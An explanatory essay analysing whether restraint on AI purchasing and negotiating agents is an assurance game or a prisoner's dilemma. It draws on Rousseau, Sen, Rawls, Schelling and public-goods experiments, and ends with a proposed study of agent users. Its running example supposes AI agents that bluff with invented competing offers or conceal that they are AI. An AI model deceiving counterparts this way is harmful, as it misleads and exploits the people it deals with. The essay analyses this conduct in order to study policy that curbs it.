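# Restraint on AI agents as an assurance game among users and firms

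## What does it mean to call restraint an assurance game?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as buying, negotiating or sending messages. The person or firm it acts for is its principal, and whoever it deals with (a person, a firm or another agent) is the counterpart. Such agents are now ordinary consumer products. OpenAI launched a line called Dots in September 2026 and opened it to subscribers who pay $20 a month in December. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that a Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user gives it access to. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and asks for approval before sensitive actions.

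That request for approval protects the user but does little for the recipient of the email, whose interests are the concern here. An agent shows restraint when it forgoes gains for its principal that come from deceiving, exploiting or harming others. Suppose a user sends an agent to buy a used sofa listed at $400. The agent could falsely claim that another seller has offered the same sofa for $300, but a restrained agent would not. If a landlord would answer more freely if he thought he was talking to a person, a restrained agent still tells him that it is an AI. If a shop lists a $1,900 camera at $19, an obvious mistake, a restrained agent points it out instead of ordering ten. In all these cases the user may lose something, at least in the short term.

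A restrained agent, then, is one whose rules forbid such gains, while an unrestrained agent leaves the choice to its principal. The economists Ao and Wu (2026) make the same distinction in a mathematical model in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*. They contrast it with Dan Hendrycks's (2023) argument that AI systems free to choose have a competitive advantage, because they can behave well when that is useful and keep other profitable options open. If he is right, competition will tend to eliminate restraint.

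A more hopeful view is that many users and firms might gladly accept restraint on their own agents if they were sure that everyone else's agents were under the same restraint. On this view, they lack assurance, meaning good reason to believe that others will be restrained. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, call this kind of situation an assurance game and have a fairly exact way of telling it apart from situations that only look the same.

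### Two firms and a bluff

Suppose a pump maker buys motors from a motor maker, which in turn buys pumps for its own factory. Each firm uses an AI agent to bargain over what it buys. Each agent can choose to bluff by inventing a cheaper offer from another supplier. The two firms deal only once, so neither has to worry about retaliation, and each firm's gain is measured in thousands of dollars.

If neither agent bluffs, the firms settle quickly at fair prices and each gains 3. If only one bluffs, its firm gets discounts it had no claim to and gains 5, while the other firm gives away its margin and gains 0. If both bluff, neither firm can trust what the other's agent writes, so negotiations take longer, some worthwhile orders fall through, and each firm gains 1. Each cell of the table lists the pump maker's gain first.

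| Money payoffs | Motor maker does not bluff | Motor maker bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Pump maker does not bluff** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Pump maker bluffs** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists use letters for these four payoffs. T, for temptation, is the payoff for exploiting a restrained counterpart (5). R is the payoff for mutual restraint (3), and P is the payoff for mutual exploitation (1). S, the sucker's payoff, is what a restrained firm gets when its counterpart exploits it (0).

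If the motor maker is honest, the pump maker gets 5 by bluffing and 3 by being honest. If the motor maker bluffs, the pump maker gets 1 by bluffing and 0 by being honest. The pump maker should therefore bluff whatever the motor maker does. The table is symmetrical, so the motor maker reasons the same way. Both bluff, and each gets 1 when each could have had 3.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story of two prisoners, questioned separately, who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. Mutual bluffing is the only equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither firm can gain by changing its choice alone. The ordering can also fit two competitors that never trade with each other but buy from the same suppliers, because the one whose agent bluffs gets its parts cheaper and undercuts the other.

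A promise of honesty from the motor maker would not help, even if the pump maker fully believed it, because the pump maker would still get 5 by being dishonest and only 3 by being honest. The economist Runge (1984) wrote in *The Causes and Consequences of the Commons Dilemma in Natural Resource Economics* that expectations about other people are "simply irrelevant" in a prisoner's dilemma.

But the table counts only money, and people who run firms care about other things too. Suppose the pump maker's owner values a deal in which both sides were straight with each other, and values it as much as an extra $3,000. Ao and Wu write this added benefit as b. A principal gets b only when both sides are restrained. She gets nothing extra for being honest with a cheat, so she is no saint. With b = 3, mutual restraint is now worth 3 + 3 = 6 to her. If the motor maker's owner feels the same way, the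 table becomes:

| Payoffs with b = 3 | Motor maker does not bluff | Motor maker bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Pump maker does not bluff** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **Pump maker bluffs** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the motor maker is going to bluff, the pump maker still does better by bluffing (1 against 0). If the motor maker is going to be honest, the pump maker now does better by being honest too (6 against 5). Its best choice now depends on what it expects the motor maker to do. This is an assurance game, with one equilibrium where both firms are honest and another where both bluff. Both firms prefer the honest one, but if both are bluffing, neither firm can reach it alone, because the first to stop bluffing drops from 1 to 0.

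The money payoffs in both games are those in the first table, and the games differ only in how the owners value the outcomes. For the game to be an assurance game, b must be larger than T − R, which is 2 in this example. An owner with b = 1 values mutual honesty at 4, still less than the 5 she can get by bluffing, so she remains in a prisoner's dilemma.

It also takes two. If the pump maker's owner has b = 3 and the motor maker's owner has none, the motor maker will bluff whatever happens. The pump maker, knowing this, bluffs too, and mutual bluffing is again the only equilibrium. And real principals often will not know. Ao and Wu assume that preferences are private, so that two people who would both be honest with an honest counterpart may fail to recognise each other and act defensively. They call such preferences dormant: present in the population, with no effect on what anyone does. (How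 confident a principal has to be depends on the payoffs; with these numbers she needs to think honesty at least as likely as a bluff.)

### From the stag hunt to hockey helmets

Game theorists also call the assurance game a stag hunt, after a passage by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. In *A Dissertation on the Origin and Foundation of the Inequality of Mankind* (1755), Rousseau imagined early people hunting a deer together. Each could see that the hunt would succeed only if he kept to his post. But if a hare came within his reach, he would go after it "without scruple" and care very little that his companions missed their prey. In the modern game, each hunter prefers his share of the stag to a hare, and a hare to nothing, and the stag escapes unless everybody stays put. A hunter therefore does best to stay if he expects the others to stay, and otherwise to chase the hare.

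The modern version of the stag hunt changes the hunter's motive. Rousseau's people "hardly thought of the morrow", and his hunter would apparently chase the hare even if he were certain of his companions. The game theorists' hunter can think ahead, but he leaves because he doubts the others. A firm whose agent bluffs might be shortsighted like the first hunter or distrustful like the second, and the two look the same from the outside.

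The term "assurance" comes from the economist Amartya Sen. His paper on how much a society should save for the future, *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (Sen 1967), compares two games with many players, which *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond 2008) restates. In the "isolation paradox", a prisoner's dilemma with many players, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, yet each player does better by defecting whatever the rest do. In the "assurance problem", cooperating is a player's best choice if and only if all the others cooperate. Hammond adds that one way to turn an isolation paradox into an assurance problem is to change what the players want, for instance by giving them some satisfaction from doing their part, as the b in the second table does.

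Sen's condition is strict. With two firms, "all the others" means one firm, but in a market of a thousand, a single known bluffer would be enough to release the other 999 from restraint. Later writers mostly use a looser condition. For example, the philosopher John Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1999) that people with a sense of justice do their share when they believe that others, "or sufficiently many of them", will do theirs.

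Rawls, whose book first appeared in 1971, credited the distinction to Sen and used it to explain why states have to enforce the payment of taxes. The familiar reason is the free rider, someone who does not cooperate even when others do. An army protects a citizen from invasion whether or not he has paid, so he is tempted not to pay. Rawls thought there was a second reason. Even if every citizen were willing to pay a fair share, each would still want to know that the others were paying, and in a large society nobody can check. So even just people need a binding rule with penalties, to reassure them that others will pay. Rawls expected these penalties to be mild and perhaps never applied. He made a similar point about the two prisoners, whose problem would be solved if it were shared knowledge between them that both held to principles of justice. Without that shared knowledge, two just prisoners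 who distrusted each other could still both confess.

The example closest to firms and their agents comes from ice hockey. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) opens with a *Newsweek* report on players who skated bareheaded even after an opponent's stick had badly injured Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. One player called it foolish to go without a helmet but said he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind. Another player, Don Awrey, announced that he would start wearing one whatever anybody said, but Schelling, an economist, remarked that Boston television viewers could see he did not. A column in the Taipei Times (2005), written after Schelling won the Nobel Prize, made the more general point that players left alone skate without helmets, yet in secret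 ballots almost always favour a rule that requires them.

The helmet example may mix a prisoner's dilemma with an assurance game, because *Newsweek* gave several reasons why players went without helmets. Many believed that a helmet would make them less effective and put them at a disadvantage. If that was their whole reason, each would gain an edge by going without one even when everyone else wore one, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Other players feared ridicule, which mostly disappears once everyone wears a helmet, so their situation was much closer to an assurance game. Both groups would vote for a rule requiring helmets, because people in either game prefer everyone restrained to no one restrained (R is greater than P in both tables). Their votes therefore don't show what each would do if everyone else were restrained and he was free to choose.

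Schelling also noticed that a rule can change how people judge someone who takes a precaution. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but nobody thinks a baseball batter is timid for wearing one when the league requires it. Similarly, a manager who forbids the firm's purchasing agent to bluff may look soft to colleagues while rivals bluff freely, but could look merely law-abiding if every firm had to do the same.

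### The claim in two parts

The hopeful view, applied to AI agents, combines a claim about what principals want with a claim about what they believe, and either claim could be true without the other.

The claim about preferences is that many principals would rather deal honestly with an honest counterpart than exploit one (R + b > T), and would rather bluff than be the only honest party (P > S). Such people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate when enough others do. Ao and Wu justify including them in the model by citing experiments by Fischbacher and colleagues (2001), but grant that the experiments do not settle the exact form of b.

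The claim about beliefs is that these same principals currently lack good reason to expect restraint from others, so they choose unrestrained agents or let their agents bluff. If both claims are true, giving principals assurance while changing nothing else will lead many of them to accept restrained agents voluntarily.

Universal bluffing would not confirm any of this, because it would occur both if principals were willing to restrain their agents but doubted that the other side would do the same, and if they simply wanted the money. To separate the two explanations, one has to find out what principals do when they are confident that the other side will show restraint. If they still bluff, their b is either absent or too small.

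Showing that people's choices depend on what they expect of others is also not enough to establish an assurance game. Runge's paper on herders who share a pasture shows how easily this argument goes wrong. He objected to the habit of calling their problem a prisoner's dilemma, correctly pointing out that how many animals a herder should graze depends on how many the others graze. But he went on to conclude that if herders could be assured that the others would hold back to the level best for the group, there would be no reason to expect overgrazing.

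His own equations give a reason. In his model each of N identical herders chooses an output y, gets a private benefit B(y), and suffers damage D that depends on everyone's output together. At the level that is best for the group, the benefit of a little more output to the herder who produces it equals the damage it does to all N herders added up:

B′(y) = N × D′(Ny)

The herder bears only one Nth of that damage. With ten herders, an extra animal that brings its owner $10 does $1 of harm to each herder, including the owner, who still gains $9. His best choice varies with what the others do, but even if he is certain that they are holding back, he gains by adding animals. Assurance alone will therefore not stop him, and he would need something like b as well.

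### What each game asks of policy

Schelling divided bad outcomes of this sort by what people would need to escape them. In some cases, the better set of choices is "self-enforcing" once people confidently expect it, and the difficulty is getting everyone to switch. In others, such as the prisoner's dilemma, people need coercion, an enforceable contract, or some other way to make each person's choice depend on everyone else's.

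The bluffing example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a regulator fines firms whose agents bluff. In the prisoner's dilemma, bluffing against an honest counterpart brings 5 instead of 3, so the expected fine has to be more than 2, or $2,000 per round of deals. If the regulator catches one bluff in ten, the fine itself must exceed $20,000. It also has to stay in place, because both firms will go back to bluffing as soon as the regulator stops enforcing it, even though each was entirely confident of the other's honesty until then.

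In the assurance game, an expected fine of just over 1 is enough to make honesty the better choice whatever the other firm does. A firm that faces a bluffer does better by staying honest (0 against slightly less than 0), and a firm that faces an honest counterpart already prefers honesty. Once both are honest and each expects the other to remain so, the regulator could drop the fine and neither would have a reason to change, since 6 is still more than 5. This is Rawls's mild penalty that nobody ever has to pay. A pledge, a visible mark on a restrained agent or a certificate might have the same effect, so long as principals have good grounds to believe it.

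Mistaking a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance game does more harm than the reverse mistake. Heavy policing of an assurance game wastes money, but a campaign of reassurance in a prisoner's dilemma can make things worse. A firm there gains only 1 by bluffing if it expects its counterpart to bluff, but 2 if it believes its counterpart is honest, so every firm the campaign persuades has a little more reason to bluff.

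Most markets will have principals of both kinds, so the choice between policies is less clear-cut than the two tables suggest. If the pump maker's owner has b = 3 and the motor maker's owner cares only about money, a fine must be large enough and last long enough to keep the motor maker honest. The pump maker would have been honest with an honest counterpart anyway, and the fine on the motor maker assures it that it has one.

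## How can assurance preferences be told apart from plain self-interest?

A regulator choosing between a heavy fine and a light one would like to know whether the pump maker's owner is a conditional cooperator or wants only money. The regulator might ask whether the owner would accept a rule that forbids both firms' agents from bluffing. Like the hockey players voting on helmets, the owner would say yes either way, because the rule would raise her payoff from 1 to 3 if she wants only money and from 1 to 6 if she is a conditional cooperator with b = 3.

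Both kinds of owner would also refuse to be the only firm under the rule, since that would lower their payoff from 1 to 0. So an owner can truthfully say that she will accept the rule if her rivals have to accept it too, and still intend to bluff as soon as she can do so alone. How strongly she supports the rule doesn't show which kind of owner she is either. The owner with b = 3 gains 5 from the rule and a money-minded owner with the same amount of business gains 2, but a money-minded owner with three times as much business gains 6.

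### Four situations and an exemption

The two owners can be told apart by asking each about a case that rules normally exclude, in which the rule binds everyone except the owner being asked. The table shows what the pump maker's owner gets in each of four situations, assuming the motor maker bluffs whenever it is free to.

| Who must not bluff | Owner who wants only money | Owner with b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
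| No one | 1 | 1 |
| Only the pump maker | 0 | 0 |
| Both firms | 3 | 6 |
| Only the motor maker | 5 by bluffing, 3 by honesty | 5 by bluffing, 6 by honesty |

The money-minded owner ranks the exemption first, then the common rule, then no rule, and a rule for herself alone last. The owner with b = 3 likes the common rule and the exemption equally, because she would be honest under either. She also ranks no rule next and a rule for herself alone last.

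Asking owners whether they would like an exemption isn't enough, because an honest owner might gladly accept one to avoid paperwork or the risk of a fine for an innocent mistake. The exemption test is therefore whether she uses it to exploit the others when they are all bound and she can do so without loss to herself.

The exemption comes "at no cost" only if there is no fine, no chance that the motor maker finds out and retaliates on the next order, and no risk that one firm's bluffing brings down the rule for everybody. Otherwise a money-minded owner may stay honest out of prudence. The exemption also has to go to one principal at a time. If both firms have one and know it, neither has any assurance that the other will stay honest.

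An owner who leaves the exemption unused has a b of at least 2. Varying the gain from bluffing would show more exactly how much an owner cares about honest dealing, because the extra gain at which she starts to bluff is her b. If bluffing brought 3.5 instead of 5, for example, even an owner with b = 1 would stay honest.

Someone who is honest with everybody, even cheats, will also pass the test, but she doesn't need assurance. To tell her apart from a conditional cooperator, we must also ask what she does when she knows the motor maker will bluff, since a conditional cooperator would bluff back.

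### The second mover

Economists have a laboratory version of both questions, the sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. A second mover whose partner has just cooperated is in the position of the exempt pump maker. She chooses between R and T knowing that her partner can no longer change his move, so her choice shows which outcome she prefers, not what she expects him to do.

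Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, analysed sessions run in 2003 with 96 students in Zurich. The payoffs were 50 units for exploiting a cooperative partner (T), 30 for mutual cooperation (R), 10 for mutual defection (P) and 5 for being exploited (S). Ten units were worth 3 Swiss francs, so a student who exploited a cooperative partner earned an extra 6 francs (about $3.50). Each student chose a move as first mover and a reply to each possible move as second mover. A die roll then determined which role each student's decision counted for.

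As second movers, 38% of the students copied the first mover, 47% always defected, 9% always cooperated, and 6% did the opposite of the first mover. By the exemption test, just under half declined to exploit a partner who had cooperated, and about a fifth of those would have cooperated with a defector as well.

First moves were a much poorer guide to what the students wanted. When moving first, 56% cooperated, including 13 of the 45 who always defected as second movers. Those 13 were not necessarily confused, because a purely selfish student who guessed the reply rates correctly had a slight reason to cooperate first. At the rates in the experiment, cooperating first earned about 16.7 units on average, compared with about 16.3 for defecting first. Similarly, a firm that restrains its agents before its rivals do may only be hoping that the rivals will follow.

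Miettinen and colleagues also paid the students for accurate guesses about one another. Those who matched the first mover expected 67% of people to answer cooperation with cooperation, while those who always defected expected 35%. The true figure was 47%. People seem to assume that others are like themselves, so it is hard to take an owner's explanation at face value when she says she bluffs because everybody does. She might stop if others did, or she might prefer to bluff whatever they do and assume that they share her preference.

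### Why would anyone leave the money?

A person who shows restraint to return kindness may feel that she owes nothing to a counterpart whom the law has forced to be honest. A person who shows restraint because she dislikes unequal outcomes has no reason to treat forced honesty differently from voluntary honesty.

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, put the dislike of inequality into a formula. For two people it reads:

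utility = own payoff − α × (how far the other is ahead) − β × (how far one is ahead oneself)

The weight α measures something like envy, and β something like guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β and that β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, a person who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person.

Suppose the motor maker is honest. If the pump maker is honest too, they end up level and its owner's utility is R. If it bluffs, it gets T while the motor maker gets S, so it is ahead by T − S and its owner's utility is T − β(T − S). She therefore does at least as well by being honest if

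R ≥ T − β(T − S), or β ≥ (T − R)/(T − S)

With the money payoffs of the bluffing example, this threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = 0.4. An owner with exactly that weight gains 2 by bluffing and loses 2 to discomfort at being 5 ahead. If the motor maker bluffs, honesty gives the other owner S − α(T − S), which is below P however small α is, so she bluffs as well. Two owners whose β is above 0.4 are therefore in an assurance game even without the bonus b. As Fehr and Schmidt pointed out, if only one of them is above 0.4, mutual defection is again the only equilibrium.

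The threshold falls when a bluff hurts the victim more. If being exploited left the motor maker with a loss of 2 instead of a payoff of zero, the pump maker's owner would need a β of only 2/7, or about 0.29. On this theory, people should find it easier to forgo a bluff that ruins someone than one that only reduces the victim's profit.

In the rough distribution that Fehr and Schmidt fitted to bargaining experiments, 30% of people have a β of 0, 30% have 0.25 and 40% have 0.6, so 40% would meet the threshold of 0.4. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled estimates from 40 articles and found a mean β of 0.331, with a 95% interval from 0.266 to 0.396. A person with the mean β would therefore fall just short of the threshold. But estimates vary a great deal between people and between studies, and the mean doesn't show how many people are above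 0.4.

A more direct check is to measure each person's β in one game and see whether it predicts what she does in another. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, asked people to choose between keeping £20 while a stranger got nothing and taking some smaller, equal amount each. Someone indifferent between the £20 and £12 each has a β of 0.4. The same people also played a sequential prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs put the threshold at 0.3. Of the 20 people below the threshold, 16 exploited a cooperative first mover, as the theory predicts, but so did 22 of the 41 above it. Inequality aversion is therefore related to restraint, but it is too weak a predictor to identify which principals would leave an exemption unused.

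Plain generosity explains conditional cooperation less well. Suppose the pump maker's owner adds a fraction θ of the motor maker's payoff to her own. She will be honest with an honest counterpart only if θ is at least 2/3, since 3 + 3θ must be at least 5. But she will be honest even with a bluffer once θ exceeds 1/4, because 5θ is then greater than 1 + θ. Anyone generous enough to pass the exemption test would therefore also let bluffers exploit her. For the same reason, altruism could not explain any of the 36 conditional cooperators in the Zurich experiment.

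Miettinen and colleagues compared six such theories by the share of students whose choices and stated beliefs each could fit. Pure self-interest fitted 28%, altruism 44% and inequality aversion 60%. Three others fitted 82% or 83%: a concern for total welfare that depends on who is ahead, the same concern with reciprocity added, and a partly Kantian rule of acting as one would want everybody to act. When the researchers corrected for the fact that flexible theories fit more easily, the Kantian rule came first and inequality aversion second, but other scoring methods gave different orders. Researchers can identify conditional cooperators from two-person choices with a handful of payoffs, but they may not be able to tell why those people cooperate.

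Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, tried to separate the motives by removing them one at a time. In their experiment, 191 students in Prague played in groups of four. Each student had ten tokens to keep or give to a common project. Every token given paid 0.75 tokens to each of the four members, so it cost the giver a quarter of a token and earned the group three tokens in total. The students stated in a table how much they would give for each possible average gift by the other three.

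In the standard version, the other three had chosen their own gifts, and students gave 0.495 tokens more for each extra token the others gave on average. In a second version, the other three's gifts copied the choices of people outside the group, so a large gift was no sign of kindness. The response hardly changed, at 0.492. When a computer drew the gifts at random, so that there was no human example to follow either, the response fell to 0.440. In the last version, the number in the table was unrelated to anyone's gift. Students had no reason to respond to it, but they still gave 0.322 tokens more for each extra unit.

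If the motives add up, as Katuščák and Miklánek assumed, reciprocity explains almost none of the conditional cooperation in this experiment, conformity about a tenth and inequality aversion about a quarter. The remaining two thirds is mostly confusion, or anchoring on whatever number is on the page. When they reran the first and last versions with separate groups and clearer instructions, that remainder fell to 59%, and to 45% among students who had answered every quiz question correctly.

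The result partly supports and partly weakens the hopeful view of AI agents. Students matched gifts that a computer had imposed almost as closely as gifts that people had chosen, which suggests that restraint required by law could reassure people nearly as well as voluntary restraint. But perhaps half of the apparent willingness to match others comes from misreading the game. Misreading probably affected the Zurich figures less, because a choice between two moves is easier to understand than a table with eleven amounts to fill in. However, the Zurich experiment had no version with a meaningless cue to confirm this.

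### Markets and surveys

Observing firms in a competitive market would not replace the test. Fehr and Schmidt showed that under some kinds of competition, a single selfish player can lead many very fair-minded ones to act selfishly, because none of them can prevent the unequal outcome alone and each might as well have the advantage herself. A market full of bluffing agents could therefore include many owners who would not use an exemption.

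Surveys can at least describe the exemption to people, but a respondent who promises to keep her agent honest gives up nothing by saying so, whereas a student in Zurich who cooperated with a cooperator gave up 6 francs. The respondent may also want to look good. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) includes people's concern for their image, in their own eyes and in other people's, among the influences on prosocial behaviour.

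Respondents may also try to guess what the researcher hopes to hear. Katuščák and Miklánek estimated from earlier experiments that this could account for at most 22% of the response to their meaningless number. Their students were moving tokens in private, for money. A survey that asks people whether they would let an agent deceive a stranger makes the respectable answer much more obvious, so the distortion there could well be larger.

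Another difficulty with surveys about agents is that some people would rather not use one. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which groups had to reach a shared target or risk losing money. Delegating the decisions to artificial agents made the groups more successful, but most participants said afterwards that they would prefer to play themselves. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of bargaining among several parties, 44% of people preferred an AI advisor, whose suggestions they could change, to a coach or to a delegate that would have saved them effort by bargaining for them.

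If a survey offers only a restrained and an unrestrained agent, people like these have to pick one, and their choice may have more to do with control than with honesty. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) avoids this by introducing participants to three AI advisors and then asking which, if any, they would consult, allow to draft a message, or allow to act for them. None of these studies offers people an exemption from a restraint that binds everyone else, but any study that does should also let them choose no agent.

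### A study of people who use agents

Such a study might recruit 1,000 adults who already let AI agents buy or sell for them, and pair them at random for a single anonymous deal. The payoffs could be $10 for T, $6 for R, $2 for P and nothing for S, twice those in the bluffing example. Participants would first vote on a rule that stops both agents from bluffing. Each would then decide whether her agent bluffs in three cases: when software prevents the other agent from bluffing, when the other agent is certain to bluff, and when the other participant is free to choose and she doesn't know what he will do. In the third case she would also guess how many people choose honesty, with a small prize for accuracy. The experimenters would pay out on one case, drawn at random, and use codes instead of names so that they could not tell who had bluffed.

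| Type of principal | Counterpart cannot bluff | Counterpart will bluff | Counterpart's choice unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only money | Bluffs | Bluffs | Bluffs |
| Conditional cooperator | Honest | Bluffs | Honest if she expects honesty |
| Honest with everyone | Honest | Honest | Honest |

Suppose that of every 100 participants, 85 vote for the rule, 45 stay honest when the counterpart cannot bluff, and 10 of those 45 stay honest even with a bluffer. The other 35 are conditional cooperators. If 25 of them bluff when they are unsure, and most of those 25 expect to meet a bluffer, the assurance reading has good support. Good reason to expect honesty would then make those 25 honest, while the 55 who bluff even when the counterpart cannot would still need a penalty. To test this, the experimenters could truthfully tell a random half of the participants that their counterpart is very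 likely to be honest, and see whether the 25 switch.

If instead only 15 in 100 stay honest when the counterpart cannot bluff, most of the 85 votes came from people who want their rivals restrained but would exploit them given the chance. That would support the self-interest reading. A third possibility is that nearly all of the 35 conditional cooperators are already honest when they are unsure. They would then have the preferences the hopeful view describes, but a lack of assurance would be stopping few of them from being honest.

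A few additions would deal with the other explanations:

- To measure reciprocity, half the participants would learn that the counterpart chose a restrained agent, and the other half that the experimenters imposed one. More honesty in the first group would mean that people reward goodwill, and that a legal requirement would reassure them less than a voluntary choice.
- To catch confusion, some participants would see only whether software restrains an agent in an unrelated deal. Anyone who adjusts to that is following a cue that has no bearing on her own deal.
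- To see how far surveys mislead, another group would answer the same questions without any money at stake. If many more of them turn down the chance to exploit a restrained counterpart, surveys overstate the number of conditional cooperators.

In every case, participants should also be free to do without the agent and write their own messages, including bluffs. The experimenters could then add a case in which software restrains both agents, and see which participants drop their agent so they can bluff themselves. Outside the laboratory, a rule that covers only agents would likewise leave every principal free to bluff in person.

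## How many people cooperate when others do?

In the sequential prisoner's dilemma that Miettinen and colleagues analysed, 38% of the students were conditional cooperators. That figure comes from 96 people and a single set of payoffs. Economists have measured the share in many other experiments since 2001, and it varies a good deal with the payoff from exploiting a cooperator and with how researchers classify people.

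### Twenty tokens and a common project

Most of these experiments use the public goods game. Four people get 20 tokens each, which the experimenter later exchanges for money. Each decides in private how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, whoever gave it. A member who gives g tokens therefore ends up with

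20 − g + 0.4 × (all four contributions added together)

Each token a member gives costs her 1 and returns 0.4 to her, so she is 0.6 worse off, but the group gains because its four members together receive 1.6. If all four keep everything, each ends with 20 tokens, and if all four give everything, each ends with 32. If one member keeps her tokens while the other three give all of theirs, she ends with 20 + 24 = 44 and they end with 24 each. A member who gives all her tokens while the others keep theirs ends with 8. Keeping pays more whatever the others do, so in money terms this is a prisoner's dilemma with four players.

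Sellers on an online marketplace are in a similar position if buyers can't tell whose agents lie. A false claim by one seller's agent wins that seller a sale but makes buyers slightly warier of all sellers.

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, designed an experiment to distinguish selfish players from conditional cooperators who expect others to give little. Each of 44 first-year students in Zurich made two decisions without knowing what anyone else had done. They first chose how much to contribute, then filled in a table stating what they would give for each whole-number average contribution by the other three players, from 0 to 20 tokens.

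A four-sided die then picked one member of each group whose table would count, while the other three gave their ordinary contributions. Suppose those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth had written 5 in the row for 6. The project then received 23 tokens, and she earned 24.2, made up of the 15 she kept and 9.2 from the project. Any row could decide a student's earnings, so the students had reason to take every row seriously. They also knew that they would play only once, so none could gain by building a reputation.

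Half of the students (22) gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen, or 30%, wrote zero in every row. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, and beyond that gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

When the others give all 20 tokens, a student is in much the same position as the pump maker with an exemption. The 13 free riders exploit the others in that position. The six whose contributions rise and then fall are also a problem for the hopeful view, because they would look like conditional cooperators in a market where restraint was patchy but would start to exploit the others as restraint became nearly universal.

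Even the 22 conditional cooperators mostly gave a little less than the people they were responding to. Only four matched the others exactly, and only 12% of the entries in the 22 tables were higher than what the others gave. Fischbacher and colleagues called this tendency to give less a "self-serving bias".

### How solid is the figure of one half?

The main result has held up in replications. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) collected 17 of them, with more than 7,000 observations. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, free riding was also frequent, and very few people gave a substantial amount regardless of what others did. Herrmann and Thöni repeated the experiment in Russia and found a share of conditional cooperators comparable to what Fischbacher and colleagues had found in Zurich, but a different mix of other types.

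The exact share depends on how researchers define a conditional cooperator, and Thöni and Volk found that the replications had not all used the same definition. Under the 2001 definition, a person counts as a conditional cooperator if her contributions reliably rise with the others', even if they rise only from 0 to 4 tokens. *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022) reports that the 551 participants in six earlier experiments filled in the table in 397 different ways, 381 of which were used by only one person each.

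Fallucchi and colleagues also sorted people by which of five simple patterns their answers came closest to. Of the 44 students in the 2001 experiment, 27% came closest to matching the others one for one, 20% to giving half as much as the others, and 43% to giving nothing. So about half of these students can be described as conditional cooperators, but only about a quarter as strong ones. That difference would matter to a firm deciding whether to trust its competitors.

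People may also match others' gifts because they misunderstand the game. Katuščák and Miklánek found that perhaps half of the average response to others' gifts came from misreading it. Fallucchi and colleagues tested for this by changing the incentives so that mechanical copying would be a visible mistake. Their 148 participants, at the University of East Anglia, filled in the table for the standard game and for three variants. In one variant, a player earned more from her first seven tokens by giving them to the project than by keeping them. If the others gave 3 on average, a player who copied them would leave both herself and the others poorer.

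In the standard game, 27% of participants were strong conditional cooperators, who matched the others' contributions one for one or nearly so. In the variants, most of these people matched only when doing so raised the group's total earnings. In the variant where giving seven tokens earned a player the most, they gave seven when the others gave less. They did much the same in the two variants where the most profitable contribution rose or fell with what the others gave. Someone who was confused or following a rule of thumb from daily life would be unlikely to switch between matching and giving the most profitable amount at the right point in all three variants.

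The 22% of the sample who gave about half as much as the others were harder to interpret. In two of the three variants, statistical tests could not clearly distinguish them from people who maximised their own earnings. The two sets of findings may be consistent if much of the confusion is among people who respond only weakly to others, while about a quarter of people understand what they could gain by free riding and choose not to.

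### Why contributions fall

When people play the game repeatedly, they usually start by giving a fair amount and end by giving very little. *Conditional Cooperation* (Gächter 2007) describes this pattern over ten rounds. Contributions fall both in groups that stay together and in groups that change every round, although people in fixed groups usually give more. When the economist James Andreoni restarted the game in an experiment published in 1988, people began to cooperate again, which they would not have done if they had simply learned that giving loses money.

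*Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the decline in contributions to the self-serving bias. In the study, 140 students in Zurich filled in the 21-row table and also played ten rounds in groups that changed every time. Each round, they guessed what the others would give and earned a small reward for accuracy. Based on their tables, 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders. Contributions began at about 8 tokens and fell by about 0.64 tokens per round.

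Averaged over all the students, the tables came close to a straight line:

own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × the others' average contribution

Suppose everyone follows this line and expects the others to give what they gave last time. If they start at 8 tokens, they next give 0.956 + 0.425 × 8 = 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1, and they level off at about 1.7. The students' contributions fell more slowly, partly because they changed their expectations slowly. A student's new guess was roughly 57% her previous guess and 42% what the others had just given. In simulations that kept this way of forming expectations but made everyone match exactly, contributions stayed at 8. People therefore expected less because the others had given less, and growing pessimism did not cause the decline.

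Free riders speed up the decline, but contributions would fall even without them. The average line includes the 23% of people who never give. Leaving them out raises the line to about 1.24 + 0.55 × the others' contribution, and contributions in a group that followed this higher line would still fall from 8 tokens to less than 3.

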